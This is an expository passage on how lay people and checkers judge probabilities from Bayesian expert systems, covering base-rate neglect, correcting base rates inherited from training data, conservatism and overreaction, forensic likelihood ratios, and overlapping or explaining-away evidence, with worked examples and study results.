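People who add the base rate to the other evidence instead of multiplying typically underestimate the effect of a change in the base rate. Suppose someone gives the base rate a tenth of the total weight. When it rises from 1% to 10%, their answer rises by 0.9 percentage points, while the correct answer in the clinic example rises by almost 40.

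The feedback experiment ended with a similar split. After 200 rounds, 34% of the students who knew the inputs were within 10 points of the answers that ignore the base rate, and 36% were within 10 points of the frequencies they had seen. The average answer, 54%, was typical of neither group. It would therefore be more useful for a hospital to ask which of its staff can check a base rate than whether people in general can, and a short test problem would help it find out. The sizes of the two groups probably vary a good deal with the problem, though. Very few of the same students had the right answer in the first round.

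Koehler's other claim, that neglecting the base rate isn't always an error, is harder to dismiss. In the cab problem, 15% may not be the right base rate. The relevant figure is the share of green cabs among those on that street at that hour. If it was 40%, the probability that the cab was green, given the witness's statement, is 73%. Someone who distrusts the 15% for this reason isn't committing a fallacy, although there is little sign that the people who answer 80% have thought of it.

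In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996) complained that even Koehler paid too little attention to the difference between permitting people to take a base rate as their probability and requiring them to. He also wanted more room for indeterminate judgments, which give a range of probabilities. If we know only that between 1% and 10% of the woman's group have the condition, then after her positive result the probability that she has it is somewhere between 7.5% and 47%, and reporting a single figure would hide that uncertainty.

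Another commentary, *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), argued that the fallacy depends on experiments that clearly label every fact as either a base rate or evidence about the individual. In the lung-cancer network, smoking could have either label. One can treat it as a finding about the patient and combine it with a base rate of 1.2%, or start from the base rate for smokers, 3.2%. Both lead to the same conclusion as long as nobody counts smoking twice. A checker who asks for "the" base rate may therefore receive either number, and needs to know which findings it already includes.

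Bayes' rule is still useful as a standard, as *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) argued in reply. It fits the present task better than most of the situations Koehler had in mind, because the system has already applied the rule to a definite base rate. The checker can ask whether that base rate suits the case without settling whether people ought to reason that way.

### Base rates that come from training data

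Someone who builds a Bayesian network by hand has to write down a base rate. A program that learns from past cases takes its base rate from the mix of cases its builders collected, often without anyone choosing it. Builders also change the mix on purpose. If only 1% of the people in the data are sick, a program can be right 99% of the time by calling everyone healthy, and one common remedy is to train it on equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

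Suppose the clinic trains such a program on 500 people with the condition and 500 without. If 400 of the sick and 50 of the healthy test positive, the program will assign an 89% probability of illness to a positive result. At the clinic, where 1% of people are ill, the true figure is 7.5%. If the builders then test the program on new cases in the same half-and-half mix, the 89% will look accurate.

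The correction takes one line:

corrected odds = reported odds × (prior odds where the program is used ÷ prior odds in the training data)

Here the reported odds are 8:1 and the training odds are 1:1, so the corrected odds are 8 × 1/99, or 8:99. This works if the sick people in the training data are like the sick people at the clinic, and the same is true of the healthy people. A lay person can work this out with a calculator, but only if someone has told her the ratio of sick to healthy people in the training data.

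A person who starts from even odds would also answer 89%, so a user who neglects base rates has no reason to be surprised by a program trained in this way. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when both biases are present. They asked 46 British adults, mostly without medical expertise, to decide from ten unspecific symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. For each patient, participants gave an answer, saw an AI tool's advice, and could then change their answer.

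Each participant used two tools, for 60 patients each. The builders had trained the first on equal numbers of the three diseases and the second on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The second tool got 95% of its training cases right, but always answering "dengue" would have got about 90% right. On evenly mixed cases it scored 73%, compared with 82% for the first tool. In the experiment, the researchers picked the cases so that each tool's advice was right exactly half the time. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the kind of mistakes the tools made.

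Participants mostly ignored the dengue-heavy tool's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to it 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. They were somewhat better at rejecting bad advice, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time compared with 58%. It seems participants noticed something was wrong with a program that kept suggesting dengue, but couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

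Participants still picked up the dengue-heavy tool's bias. In the researchers' regression, seeing the balanced tool's advice lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while seeing the dengue-heavy tool's advice raised them by more than half. Participants using the dengue-heavy tool also became more likely to choose dengue as the trials went on, even before they saw its advice for that patient. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the tool's bias and the users' base-rate neglect reinforce each other.

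That conclusion needs some caution. The tests of how the two biases interact were exploratory, because the researchers changed their analysis after registering the study plan, and they accept that the tool's suggestions may simply have anchored people. The "balanced" tool also had a wrong base rate, since dengue causes far less than a third of such illnesses in Europe. The synthetic patients came from the same artificial mix, so a participant who took "very rare" seriously and never chose dengue would have misdiagnosed many of them.

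The researchers also say that participants showed little neglect of dengue's rarity before they saw any advice. But they chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. That looks like a great deal of neglect, because dengue had only six locally acquired cases and the symptoms fit all three illnesses.

The experiment is still good evidence that lay users can sense when a tool is skewed but can't correct for it. It gives less support to the recommendation to balance the training data. Balancing may make a program's advice easier to work with, but if the program reports a probability, that figure will then need the correction above. Otherwise, people whose real chance is 7.5% will be shown 89%.

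### Asking where the number came from

A checker who can't judge a base rate by looking at it can at least ask about its history, which doesn't require any probability theory.

- Which people does it describe, and is this person one of them? For a woman whose doctor sent her because of her symptoms, the rate among people who come for routine screening is too low.
- How did those people get into the data? Builders may have used everyone who came to the clinic, only those whose records were complete, or equal numbers of sick and healthy.
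- When and where did someone collect the data? von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool built on records from a dengue outbreak, which would go on finding too much dengue after the outbreak had ended.
- Does it already include something that the user has entered as a finding? If the 10% is the rate among people with a certain symptom, entering the symptom again will count it twice.
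- Is it a measurement or an expert's estimate, and how far off could it be?

Often nobody will know the answer to the last question. The checker can then try a second base rate that seems just as reasonable, using the same correction as for the training data. Replacing 1% with 10% multiplies the woman's odds by 11, from 8:99 to 8:9. She can work this out without knowing anything about the test. If she would have the follow-up examination at either 7.5% or 47%, she can leave the question open. If she would have it only at 47%, she should find out which group she belongs to before she decides.

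## Judging how far the evidence should move the conclusion

A suitable base rate only gives the conclusion the right starting point. The checker must also judge how far the evidence should move it, and people move it sometimes too much and sometimes too little.

Researchers use the effective likelihood ratio to measure how much weight a person gives to evidence. It is the person's odds after the evidence divided by their odds before it. Suppose a juror thinks it equally likely that a suspect did or didn't leave a shoeprint. If an expert then presents evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30, the juror's odds should rise from 1:1 to 30:1, a probability of 97%. If she says 80%, her odds are only 4:1, so she has treated the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 4.

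The same final answer can imply very different ratios, depending on where the person started.

| Answer after the evidence | Effective ratio, starting from 50% | Effective ratio, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 36 |
| 97% | 32 | 291 |
| 99% | 99 | 891 |

Someone who starts at 10% and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30 should end at 77%. If she forgets her starting point and says 97%, she appears to have used a ratio of about 290, though she may have understood the expert's 30. Base-rate neglect can therefore look like overreaction to the evidence. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, point out that a small change of mind is also ambiguous, because people may have discounted the evidence or begun with a firmer belief than the researchers assumed.

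A user can do the same division with an expert system, dividing its odds with a finding by its odds without it. In the lung-cancer network, a positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer from 1.2% to 5.0%, which multiplies the odds by roughly 4.5. A doctor who knows how often X-rays are wrong can judge whether 4.5 is reasonable, even if she has no opinion about the 5.0%.

### Poker chips and conservatism

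In the 1960s, the psychologists Ward Edwards and Lawrence Phillips showed people poker chips drawn from bags to study how they change their beliefs. In an example that Edwards gave in 1968, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other contains the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant must then judge how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

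Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and each blue chip a ratio of 3/7, so every blue chip cancels a red one. That leaves four red chips, with a combined ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. If the odds start even, the correct answer is 97%. People typically said between 70 and 80%, which implies a combined ratio between 2.3 and 4. A single red chip would justify a ratio of 2.3.

The early research is known for finding this conservatism. Edwards estimated that people needed between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should have changed them. He thought that they judged each piece of evidence fairly well but went wrong when they combined the pieces. He therefore proposed that people estimate the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and that a machine multiply the ratios.

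Pathfinder, the system for lymph node diseases, works much like this, since an expert supplied most of its probabilities and the program combines them. If Edwards was right, a user who finds the system's conclusion surprisingly confident shouldn't put much trust in her surprise. She would do better to check the findings one at a time, because she can probably judge a single likelihood ratio better than the product of twelve.

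But his proposal depends on his explanation being right. If people misjudge each chip, the machine will multiply the wrong numbers. If they reason correctly but are reluctant to give an answer as extreme as 97%, their reasoning may need little correction. Experiments on jurors, described later in this section, suggest that this reluctance accounts for part of the effect.

### When people move too far

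Conservatism can't explain the cab problem, where most people change their estimate far too much on the word of a single witness. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) tried to explain both errors by separating the strength of evidence from its weight. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and the weight is how well the writer knows her. They argued that people go mainly by strength and adjust too little for weight.

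Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and we don't know which side. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 spins are equally good evidence that it favours heads. In both cases there are three more heads than tails, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 77%. But people are more confident after seeing three heads in three spins. Someone checking a diagnosis could likewise make too much of one dramatic symptom and too little of a long series of mildly abnormal readings.

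Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler suggest that people usually know which way to change their minds but only roughly how far, so they make a moderate change however strong the evidence is. As a result, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The researchers report this pattern in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets.

Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, compared urns and cabs directly. Kopp collected the data for a thesis in 1988, from only 48 people, nearly all students. But the experiment varied the story and the amount of evidence separately, whereas earlier studies had usually changed them together. Each person solved urn problems and cab problems, some with one ball or witness and some with three that agreed. The base rate averaged 15%, and each ball or witness pointed to the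 right answer about 78% of the time. The average answers to the problems worded as probabilities were as follows.

| | One piece of evidence | Three pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 38% | 88% |
| Urn problem | 38% | 36% |
| Cab problem | 60% | 72% |

Three balls should have multiplied the odds by more than 40, but measured from the stated base rate, people on average multiplied them by between 3 and 4, about what one ball justifies. In the cab problem, they effectively multiplied the odds by about 9 for one witness, where 3.5 was correct, and by about 15 for three witnesses, where the correct figure was again over 40. So the same people moved too far for one witness and not far enough for three, as Augenblick and his colleagues would predict. Kopp's own explanation is that urns draw people's attention to the base rate, while witnesses draw it to what the witnesses saw.

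The average urn estimate after one ball, 38%, was close to the correct answer because participants' errors happened to cancel out. Only 29% of participants came within three points of the correct answer, while 35% gave the base rate and 25% gave the reliability of the evidence.

Howe and his colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each person separately. In their first experiment, 107 people drew a bar chart of how likely they thought each possible share of red chips in a bag was. They then saw five chips, four red and one blue, and drew the chart again. The researchers used the two charts to estimate how much each person had relied on their first chart and how many chips' worth of evidence they had taken in. Someone who gave the chips half their proper weight would have treated them as two red chips and half a blue one.

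Most people almost completely ignored the chart they had drawn minutes earlier, and on the whole they also moderately underrated the evidence from the chips. The two errors were not systematically related, so we can't infer from someone's neglect of base rates that they also underrate evidence. People made more use of the starting distribution in two further experiments, where the researchers supplied it. That may be why Kopp's participants, who read the base rate in every urn problem, relied on it so heavily.

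The charts also show why two careful people may disagree about how much the same evidence should change their estimates. Both may expect a third of the chips in a bag to be red on average. One thinks the bag is either almost all red or almost all blue, so after drawing a single red chip she should expect over 70% red. The other thinks the bag is a mixture with somewhat more blue, so she should expect only 43% after the same draw. A user who changes their estimate more than the system after the same finding may likewise be reasoning correctly from different beliefs about the possibilities.

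### How probable is the evidence if the hypothesis is false?

A likelihood ratio compares two probabilities, but people tend to think about only one of them. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain disease are tired. If 60% of the clinic's other patients are tired too, the ratio is only 1.5, and if 90% of them are, tiredness is no evidence of the disease. Someone who considers only the patients with the disease could still mistake tiredness for strong evidence.

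In 1979, Michael Doherty and colleagues asked people which of two islands a clay pot had come from, and let them choose which facts to learn about the islands' pottery. Many asked about several features of pots from one island, when they needed to know how common the same feature was on both. The researchers called this pseudodiagnosticity, because the facts people chose seemed to help but couldn't distinguish between the islands.

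An expert system can encourage the same mistake if it justifies a diagnosis by listing the patient's symptoms that are typical of the disease. The list shows that these symptoms are probable if the diagnosis is right. To judge how much they should move the conclusion, the reader also needs to know how often patients without the disease have them.

People also weigh evidence differently depending on whether they like the conclusion it supports, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side thought the study that supported its view was the better one.

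It makes some sense to discount evidence that contradicts a belief, because a result that contradicts everything else we know is more likely to come from a faulty study. But a person's prior odds already include the belief, so if they also lower the likelihood ratio because the evidence contradicts it, they count it twice. A doctor who is sure that a patient is healthy can fairly start with low odds of disease, but she can't also treat a positive test as weaker evidence than it would be for a patient she suspected of being ill.

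### What people do with an expert's likelihood ratio

Most direct evidence on how lay people use a stated likelihood ratio comes from forensic science. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers in which researchers gave people numerical likelihood ratios for DNA, fingerprints, shoeprints or voice recordings. Many of the studies also tested words, such as "strong support", or a random-match probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person or object would match.

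Eleven of the papers examined whether people gave stronger evidence more weight, and with a few exceptions they did. But most of these studies compared only two ratios, often as far apart as 100 and 1 million. In the few that used closer ratios or more of them, people did less well. In one experiment people gave more weight to a ratio of 450 than to one of 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. In another, the average answer was roughly the same for ratios of 5 and 55, and higher but again roughly the same for ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000.

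Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort evidence into weak and strong, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. They formed this idea after seeing the results and recommend testing it with at least two values on each side. The answer format may explain part of the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100%, someone who starts from even odds and reasons perfectly will round to 100% for both 550 and 550,000. But the format can't explain why 5 and 55 had the same effect, since the correct answers would then be 83% and 98%. It also can't explain the experiment with 450 and 495,000, in which people stated odds and could give any number.

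If the boundary is real, people checking a DNA program might miss a large error. A fault that turned a ratio of 1,000 into 1 million would make the evidence look a thousand times too strong, but a jury might react to both figures in the same way.

People did much worse when researchers checked the size of the change. Nine papers compared effective ratios with the ones people had received, and in all but one the average was too low, usually by a wide margin. When people received a ratio of 1 million, the median effective ratio was often less than 10. In a study of former jurors and people from jury pools, a ratio of 25 produced median effective ratios between 4.5 and 9.0. A chart that converted prior probabilities into posterior ones didn't help, and the medians with it were 4.1 to 5.4. In a later study by the same researchers, people received a ratio in the thousands, but the effective ratio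 was 7.0 with or without a chart.

The possible exception was a study in which the typical effective ratio was about the right order of magnitude once people also saw a table of verbal labels. Morrison and colleagues give it little weight because the researchers used different answer scales before and after the evidence, and the reviewers couldn't work out how anyone had calculated a ratio from them.

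Changing the format of the likelihood ratio made no consistent difference. One study presented a ratio of 100 as a number, as a random-match probability and as a verbal statement. The median effective ratio was below 10 for all three, and individuals differed widely. The review concludes that existing research doesn't show which format is best. Nearly all of that research was designed to answer other questions, and none of it tested words that keep the form of a likelihood ratio, such as "the findings are much more probable if the suspect left the print than if someone else did".

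### Weak evidence that counts backwards

A verbal label can even move people in the wrong direction. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 is modest, but it should raise a 20% probability of guilt to 53%. Forensic scientists in Britain and elsewhere have used the phrase "weak or limited support" for ratios between 1 and 10. When the psychologist Kristy Martire and her colleagues gave mock jurors this phrase, the typical juror thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before, which the researchers named the weak-evidence effect. According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, more than half of the participants showed the effect, while those who read the number 4.5 became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty, as they should have.

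A second experiment by Martire's group measured how often each format had this effect.

| What people received | Share who moved in the wrong direction |
|---|---|
| Verbal label alone | 64% |
| Mark on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| Verbal label with the whole scale of labels and ratios | 32% |
| Number alone | 13% |

The jurors may have expected a prosecutor to bring strong evidence, and so taken "weak support" as a sign that the police had looked for something better and failed to find it. In another of Martire's experiments, weak support for the defence did not make people think the defendant more guilty, which fits this explanation, since nobody expects the defence to prove innocence. But the ratio already includes everything the expert learned from the comparison, so a juror who lowers her estimate because the result was disappointing is treating weak evidence of guilt as evidence against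 it.

Inattention probably accounts for some of the cases with numbers. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) never described the evidence as weak, yet about 7% of their online participants thought the defendant less likely to be guilty after hearing it. This happened more often with moderate evidence (9.9%) than with very strong evidence (3.7%), so inattention isn't the full explanation.

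An expert system that reports "weak evidence for cancer" could have the same effect on a patient, reassuring her when the finding should have worried her a little. Printing the direction and size of the change, as in "this finding raises the probability from 1.2% to 5.0%", makes this mistake less likely.

### Letting the expert explain

Almost all of these studies gave people a likelihood ratio, usually in writing, without explaining it. Real jurors can hear an expert explain what the number means. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) tested this with videos of an expert giving evidence about a voice recording. The expert presented a ratio of either 30 or 3,000, and explained likelihood ratios to some participants but not to others.

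The explanation made little difference. Of the 232 people who heard it, 7 (3.0%) had an effective ratio equal to the expert's, compared with 2 (0.7%) of the 272 who didn't. The answers of 13% of those who heard it and 17% of those who didn't fitted the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to take the expert's ratio itself as the odds that the voice was the suspect's. Thompson and colleagues didn't regard either difference as convincing evidence that the explanation helped.

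These counts leave out correct-looking answers from the many people who started at even odds. From even odds, a ratio of 30 leads to odds of 30:1 whether someone multiplies correctly or commits the fallacy, so the researchers couldn't tell which they had done. The procedure may have increased the number of people who started at even odds, because the researchers first asked whether the speaker was more likely to be the suspect, more likely to be someone else, or equally likely to be either, and recorded the last answer as odds of exactly 1:1.

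The explanation had a similar flaw. Its first example of Bayes' rule started from even odds, so it may have taught some people the fallacy it should have prevented. The example also used a ratio of 4, so participants had to work out for themselves how to apply the method to 30 or 3,000. Morrison and colleagues recommend using the ratio from the case and a starting point other than even odds. They still expect explanations to help, but they base this only on their own prior belief. All three experimenters are among the review's five authors.

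It is too early to conclude that explaining likelihood ratios doesn't work, but an expert shouldn't assume that an explanation has worked. Thompson and Newman's participants had read only a short statement from the expert, and they rated their understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. Nearly two-thirds of them then accepted at least one statement that treated the evidence as giving the probability that it came from the defendant.

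### Misunderstanding or reasonable doubt?

A low effective ratio doesn't prove that someone has misunderstood the evidence. An expert who reports a ratio of 1 million has usually considered only the chance that someone else would match by coincidence. The juror has to consider every way in which an innocent person could end up with a reported match, including a mix-up in the laboratory and planted evidence. If a guilty person would certainly match, the likelihood ratio of the report is

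1 ÷ (probability that the expert would report a match if the suspect were innocent)

Suppose a coincidental match has a probability of 1 in a million, a false report from the laboratory 1 in 1,000, and planted evidence 1 in 1,000. The total is just over 2 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the last two, so a juror who believes these figures ought to treat a reported ratio of 1 million as about 500.

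Thompson and Newman tested whether doubts of this kind could explain the results. They gave 541 American adults a written case about a man accused of a sexual assault. The victim couldn't identify him, and he had a seemingly credible alibi. When the forensic results were inconclusive, only 3.6% voted guilty. The participants then read that DNA on a bathroom tap, or a shoeprint on the bathroom floor, matched him. The strength of the match was given as a ratio of 100 or 1 million, or as the equivalent in another format. They also estimated how likely it was that coincidence, laboratory error or a frame-up would incriminate an innocent man in such a case. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how far each person should have moved.

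About half the participants answered on a 17-step scale, on which most steps changed the odds of guilt by a factor of about ten. DNA evidence moved them two steps on average, an effective ratio of roughly 100. This was far below 1 million, but not significantly different from what was justified given their own doubts. Shoeprints moved them only one step. Given their doubts, they should have moved about one and a half steps further, so they underused the evidence by a factor of about 30.

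The other half stated odds by filling in how many times more likely guilt was than innocence, or the reverse. Their median effective ratio was 1.5, while their doubts justified about 98. Since the case and the evidence were the same, much of this gap must come from the way people answered. Most wrote numbers with one or two digits, and a big change in odds takes more digits to express. This supports the suspicion that some conservatism is only a reluctance to state extreme figures.

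The results from the 17-step scale may also be misleading. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people chose a position on the scale without paying much attention to the numbers beside it. If the top had been 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the participants might have ticked the same boxes and appeared to use much larger ratios. An average that agrees with Bayes' rule can again hide large errors in both directions. The DNA participants' changes had a standard deviation of three steps, a factor of about a thousand.

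The participants' doubts weren't entirely logical. They thought a laboratory error less likely when the expert reported a rarer match, although he had said that his figure didn't cover such errors. The pattern appeared both among those who voted guilty and among those who voted not guilty, so confirmation bias, with people adjusting their doubts to suit their verdict, doesn't seem to explain it. Thompson and Newman think people may have assumed that the expert's figure included the other risks.

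Other studies suggest that trust affects how much weight people give evidence. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, a survey of 897 mock jurors, found that they were more sceptical of voice comparison than of fingerprints and less willing to convict on it. In the video experiment, people who thought more highly of the expert's testimony tended to have higher effective ratios. Many studies asked about guilt, although the expert's ratio concerned only where the trace came from. This gave people another good reason to move less than the ratio implied.

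Reasonable doubt about the laboratory would explain some of the failures better than others. Suppose someone thinks the laboratory would wrongly report a match in 1 case out of 100. She should then treat a ratio of 450 as 82 and a ratio of 495,000 as 100, so she is right to treat them almost alike. But she should treat 5 as 4.8 and 55 as 36, and still separate those clearly. A person who treats a ratio of 1 million as 7 must think that the laboratory would report a match for about one innocent suspect in seven. A few people may believe this of forensic laboratories, but the typical juror probably does not.

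The same limit applies to an expert system. Its likelihood ratio for a test result assumes that its probability tables are right and that someone entered the result correctly. If clerical errors put a positive result in 1% of healthy patients' records, the recorded result can't have a likelihood ratio above 100, however accurate the test is. A user may give the finding less weight than the program does because she knows how often her ward mislabels samples.

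Morrison and colleagues recommend asking people first what odds they now believe, and then what odds would follow if they applied the expert's ratio. A juror who started at even odds might answer 4:1 to the first question and 30:1 to the second. She has understood the evidence but doesn't fully trust it, so someone should ask her why.

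## Spotting evidence that overlaps or interacts

A checker can judge a single likelihood ratio by asking how often the finding turns up in people with and without the condition. With two findings, she also has to ask how they are related.

Suppose the woman at the clinic, whose positive test gave her a 7.5% chance of having the condition, also has an abnormal scan. Scans are abnormal in 50% of people with the condition and 10% of those without, so the likelihood ratio is 5. If the scan is independent of the test, her odds rise from 8:99 to 40:99, or 29%. If the second finding is only the test result copied onto another page of her record, her odds stay at 8:99.

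Most pairs of findings fall somewhere between these extremes. Harmless cysts might cause false alarms on both the test and the scan, so that 25% of the healthy people who test positive also have an abnormal scan, instead of 10%. If the figure for ill people is still 50%, the scan has a likelihood ratio of only 2 for someone who has already tested positive. In symbols, the ratio needed for the second finding is

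P(second | condition, first) ÷ P(second | no condition, first)

| How the scan relates to the test | Ratio for the scan after a positive test | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 29% |
| Partly overlapping | 2 | 14% |
| A copy | 1 | 7.5% |

Ten findings form 45 pairs, and hardly anyone could calculate whether the findings in each pair overlap or interact. Dewitt (2016), in *Determining Effective Methods of Presenting Bayesian Problems to a General Audience*, gave people without statistical training a legal case with just one forensic match, but included the match's error rates. Nobody found the correct answer. A checker's best hope is to notice that two findings overlap, even if she can't say by how much.

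### Counting one source several times

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people notice overlap when nothing about it is hidden. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers each produced an estimate, and in one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Half the participants saw those four numbers, whose average, 7.75, is the best guess. The other half saw the first computer's 12, then the average of that 12 and each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6.

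Both groups had the same information, since anyone can recover the 9 by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12. But someone who averages the four reports gets 9.9, because the first computer gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median guess was 8 in the group with separate estimates and 9.1 in the group with overlapping ones. The groups differed significantly in the expected direction in nine of the ten rounds.

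Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for removing the overlap completely, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score, reported in their appendix, was 0.68 for the first group that saw overlapping reports and 0.05 for its comparison group. Few people scored near 0.68, because most either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it almost entirely. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the task but didn't reduce the error.

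Everyone had passed a quiz that required them to calculate such averages, so they knew where the reports came from, but they mostly failed to see why it mattered. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one averaged report, although that version was easy because the averaged report was itself the right answer. Adding two more reports brought the error back without making the arithmetic any harder. In another version, participants switched between separate and overlapping reports and had to notice which kind they were getting. This lowered the average score by 0.25, about half its usual value.

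Learning to account for overlap from experience is hard. Double counting pushes beliefs too far in whichever direction the repeated source points, which is sometimes towards the truth. In the round described above, the true number was 10, so someone who ignored the overlap came closer than someone who reasoned correctly.

### Experts who have read each other's reports

People are better at recognising overlap when one expert has plainly seen another's conclusion, but they may still make little allowance for it. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal one. In the medical case, a patient had a 10% chance of a tumour, and two doctors reported that she had one. One was a novice who was right 80% of the time, and the other was a senior doctor who was right 95% of the time. Sometimes the second doctor had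 read the first one's report.

Participants rated how much the second report depended on the first at an average of 46 out of 100 when the second doctor had read the first report, and 11 when he hadn't. Yet their final probabilities averaged 84% when he had read it and 87% when he hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The correct answer is 89% if the reports are independent. If the second doctor had copied the first, it would be 68% when the senior doctor reported first and 31% when the novice did. The 84% average is hard to reconcile with a dependence rating of 46, though it isn't clearly wrong, because nobody can say exactly how much the second doctor relied on the first.

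In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch found a similar gap in a study of more than 400 people. Participants investigating a warehouse fire generally preferred to hear from an expert who hadn't seen the first report rather than one who had, but they didn't change their minds more when he agreed with it than when the other expert did. The design may have hidden an effect, because everyone read both experts' reports and had to judge each one as if they hadn't read the other.

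Other evidence is more encouraging. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* found that people were slightly more convinced by sources that agreed independently. In *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, adults' judgments came close to a Bayesian model's when the task made clear who shared information with whom. The review *Majority rules* reports that results depend on how specific the cues are. A note that "both results come from Tuesday's blood sample" will therefore probably help a reader more than a general warning that findings may be correlated.

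Correcting for dependence can go too far, because dependence sometimes makes evidence stronger. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) gives the example of a plane crash with a 50% chance of sabotage and two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who are each wrong 20% of the time when they work alone. Suppose reading a correct report from Campbell halves Bailey's error rate to 10%, and reading an incorrect one doubles it to 40%. The probability of sabotage is then as follows.

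| Reports received | Bailey worked alone | Bailey read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey: sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both: sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey: sabotage; Campbell: no sabotage | 50% | 60% |

When the experts disagree, Bailey's report is stronger evidence if she has read Campbell's, because she has seen the opposite conclusion and rejected it. If there was sabotage, the probability that Campbell misses it and Bailey still finds it is 20% × 60%, or 12%. If there wasn't, the probability that Campbell is right and Bailey contradicts him is 80% × 10%, or 8%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 50% probability of sabotage to 60%.

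The researchers asked 200 Americans to estimate how often Bailey would be wrong after reading a correct report and after reading an incorrect one. They also asked whether Bailey's having read the report made the case for sabotage stronger, weaker or neither, and compared each answer with what the person's own estimates implied. The two matched 46% of the time when the experts agreed, but only 36% of the time, about what guessing would produce, when they disagreed. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved mathematically in *Dependencies in evidential reports* that dependence can have this advantage, and again found that lay people accepted the assumptions without seeing what followed from them. A patient who dismisses a second opinion because the second doctor had read the first may therefore be ignoring good evidence, especially if the doctors disagree.

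### When one cause explains the evidence

Findings can also interact because they concern rival causes of the same thing. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have an infection and, independently, 10% take a certain drug. Either one always causes a fever, and nothing else does. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the infection and 100 take the drug. Ten are in both groups, so 190 have a fever.

A patient with a fever has a 100 in 190 chance of infection, or 53%. If a nurse then learns that he takes the drug, he is one of 100 patients, 10 of whom have the infection, so the probability falls back to 10%. This is called explaining away. If she learns instead that he doesn't take the drug, the infection is certain. The drug has no effect on infections, and if she didn't know about the fever, learning whether he takes the drug wouldn't change the probability of infection.

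A less reliable cause doesn't explain the fever away completely. If the drug gave only half its users a fever, learning that the patient took it would lower the probability of infection from 69% to 18%, which is still above the 10% base rate.

People often adjust too little, or not at all. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* found that people do explain away, but by less than the causal structure requires. It also describes earlier experiments by the psychologist Bob Rehder, in which participants tended to judge a cause equally likely in situations that called for explaining away. *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?* gives the example of a child's symptom that either abuse or a disorder could cause. Evidence of abuse should make the disorder less probable, but the paper notes that people sometimes get even the direction of the change wrong in such cases.

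Rehder thought his average combined two groups. Some participants reasoned from causes to effects, as the rule requires. Others treated the variables as things that simply go together, so finding one cause gave them a reason to expect the other.

In his thesis *Explanation and argument*, which includes experiments run with Alice Liefgreen, Tešić (2020) considers two other explanations. People may treat a base rate as a propensity, a fixed tendency like a coin's chance of landing heads. They would then leave the probability of infection at 10% when they see the fever, so they would have no increase to reverse when they learn about the drug. Or people may divide 100% among the known causes in proportion to their base rates, which Tešić calls a diagnostic split.

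In the fever example, splitting the probability evenly between the two causes gives 50%, close to the correct 53%. But if each cause had a base rate of 50%, the fever should raise the probability of infection to 67%, and learning about the drug should lower it back to 50%. Someone who splits the probability would already be at 50% before hearing about the drug, so she might not lower her estimate. She would then seem unable to explain away, although her mistake was in how she responded to the fever.

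A user who doesn't explain away may think a program is broken when it is working properly. For example, she enters a fact about a drug, the probability of an infection drops by 43 percentage points, and she sees no connection between the drug and the infection.

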